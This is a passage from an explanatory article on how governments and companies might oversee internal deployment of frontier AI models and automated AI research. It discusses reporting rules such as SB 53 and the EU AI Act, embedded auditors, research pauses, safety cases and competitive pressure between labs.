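OpenAI has also begun to admit outside assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire, and includes rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors inside the company can see a problem long before it appears in a public report. But they can't warn outsiders quickly if the company controls what they may publish, as METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic shows.

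The law provides less visibility into internal deployment than into public products, though California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of leading models. According to Pistillo, it is unclear whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service, which could include using it themselves, and to systems whose output people use in the EU. But it exempts AI that a company develops and puts into service only for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service.

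A company could argue that a model which only helps to design its successor falls under the research exemption. That argument would be harder to make if the company's lawyers or personnel department also used the model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does list the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules, including SB 53, the EU code and New York's RAISE Act of December 2025, either cover internal AI research inadequately or don't specify which indicators companies must report. SB 53 explicitly mentions internal use, so its larger gap is probably the lack of indicators. A company could describe its risk procedures at length without revealing that its research had doubled in speed.

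### Proposals to report, audit and limit

Chan and colleagues want companies to report standard figures to governments and outside auditors. To show whether an intelligence explosion is likely, companies would report what holds their research back and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research. To show whether one has begun, they would report how much of the research AI does and how quickly algorithms are improving. They would also have to say who approves wider internal use of a model and report incidents involving internal systems.

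Auditors could examine models before internal deployment, or they could be stationed permanently inside the companies, the way American regulators station inspectors at nuclear power plants. Permanent auditors would save time at the start of a crisis because they would already know the systems and the staff.

Other proposals would limit the research itself. Governments could make continued development depend on adequate monitoring, or cap how far capabilities may rise in a given period. They could prepare with data centre operators to pause particular AI research jobs, and require that some work be done on networks with no outside connection. Chan and colleagues stress that governments would have to prepare all this in advance, since an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking. Amodei makes a similar point in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares political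 institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any leading reinforcement learning run, a condition that companies could apply to themselves. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear power use, but admits that AI will be hard to assess so rigorously. A safety case also takes time to write and check, and the model it describes may have changed by the time reviewers finish.

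### Rivals and the abuse of oversight

A company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful one. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the leader is three months ahead, a six-week halt to all its research would use up half of that lead. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies describe intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research.

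Companies could try to stop together. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised with staff in September the idea of a joint voluntary pause, but that rivals may find it difficult to agree. Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement to slow down can look like a cartel. TechSpot links the companies' calls for a slowdown to an antitrust lawsuit.

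Amodei and Lifland disagree about China largely because they disagree about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. He estimates that American models are at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he rejects a complete stop partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He therefore wants to pause AI research immediately and try to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead. The 126 days that a 60-day wait might gain are only about a third of even the shorter period Amodei mentions.

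If the government has the power to stop research, officials could use it to favour one company. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous training and internal deployment, but only through a clear administrative process that prevents secretive or arbitrary decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of measuring AI risk is so poor, though he still prefers government powers to trusting the companies.

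Hearings and appeals protect companies from abuse, but they can take months. If research continues during an appeal, the system may be far more capable by the time a court rules. But an official could make a company lose its lead just by opening a case if research has to stop until the ruling.
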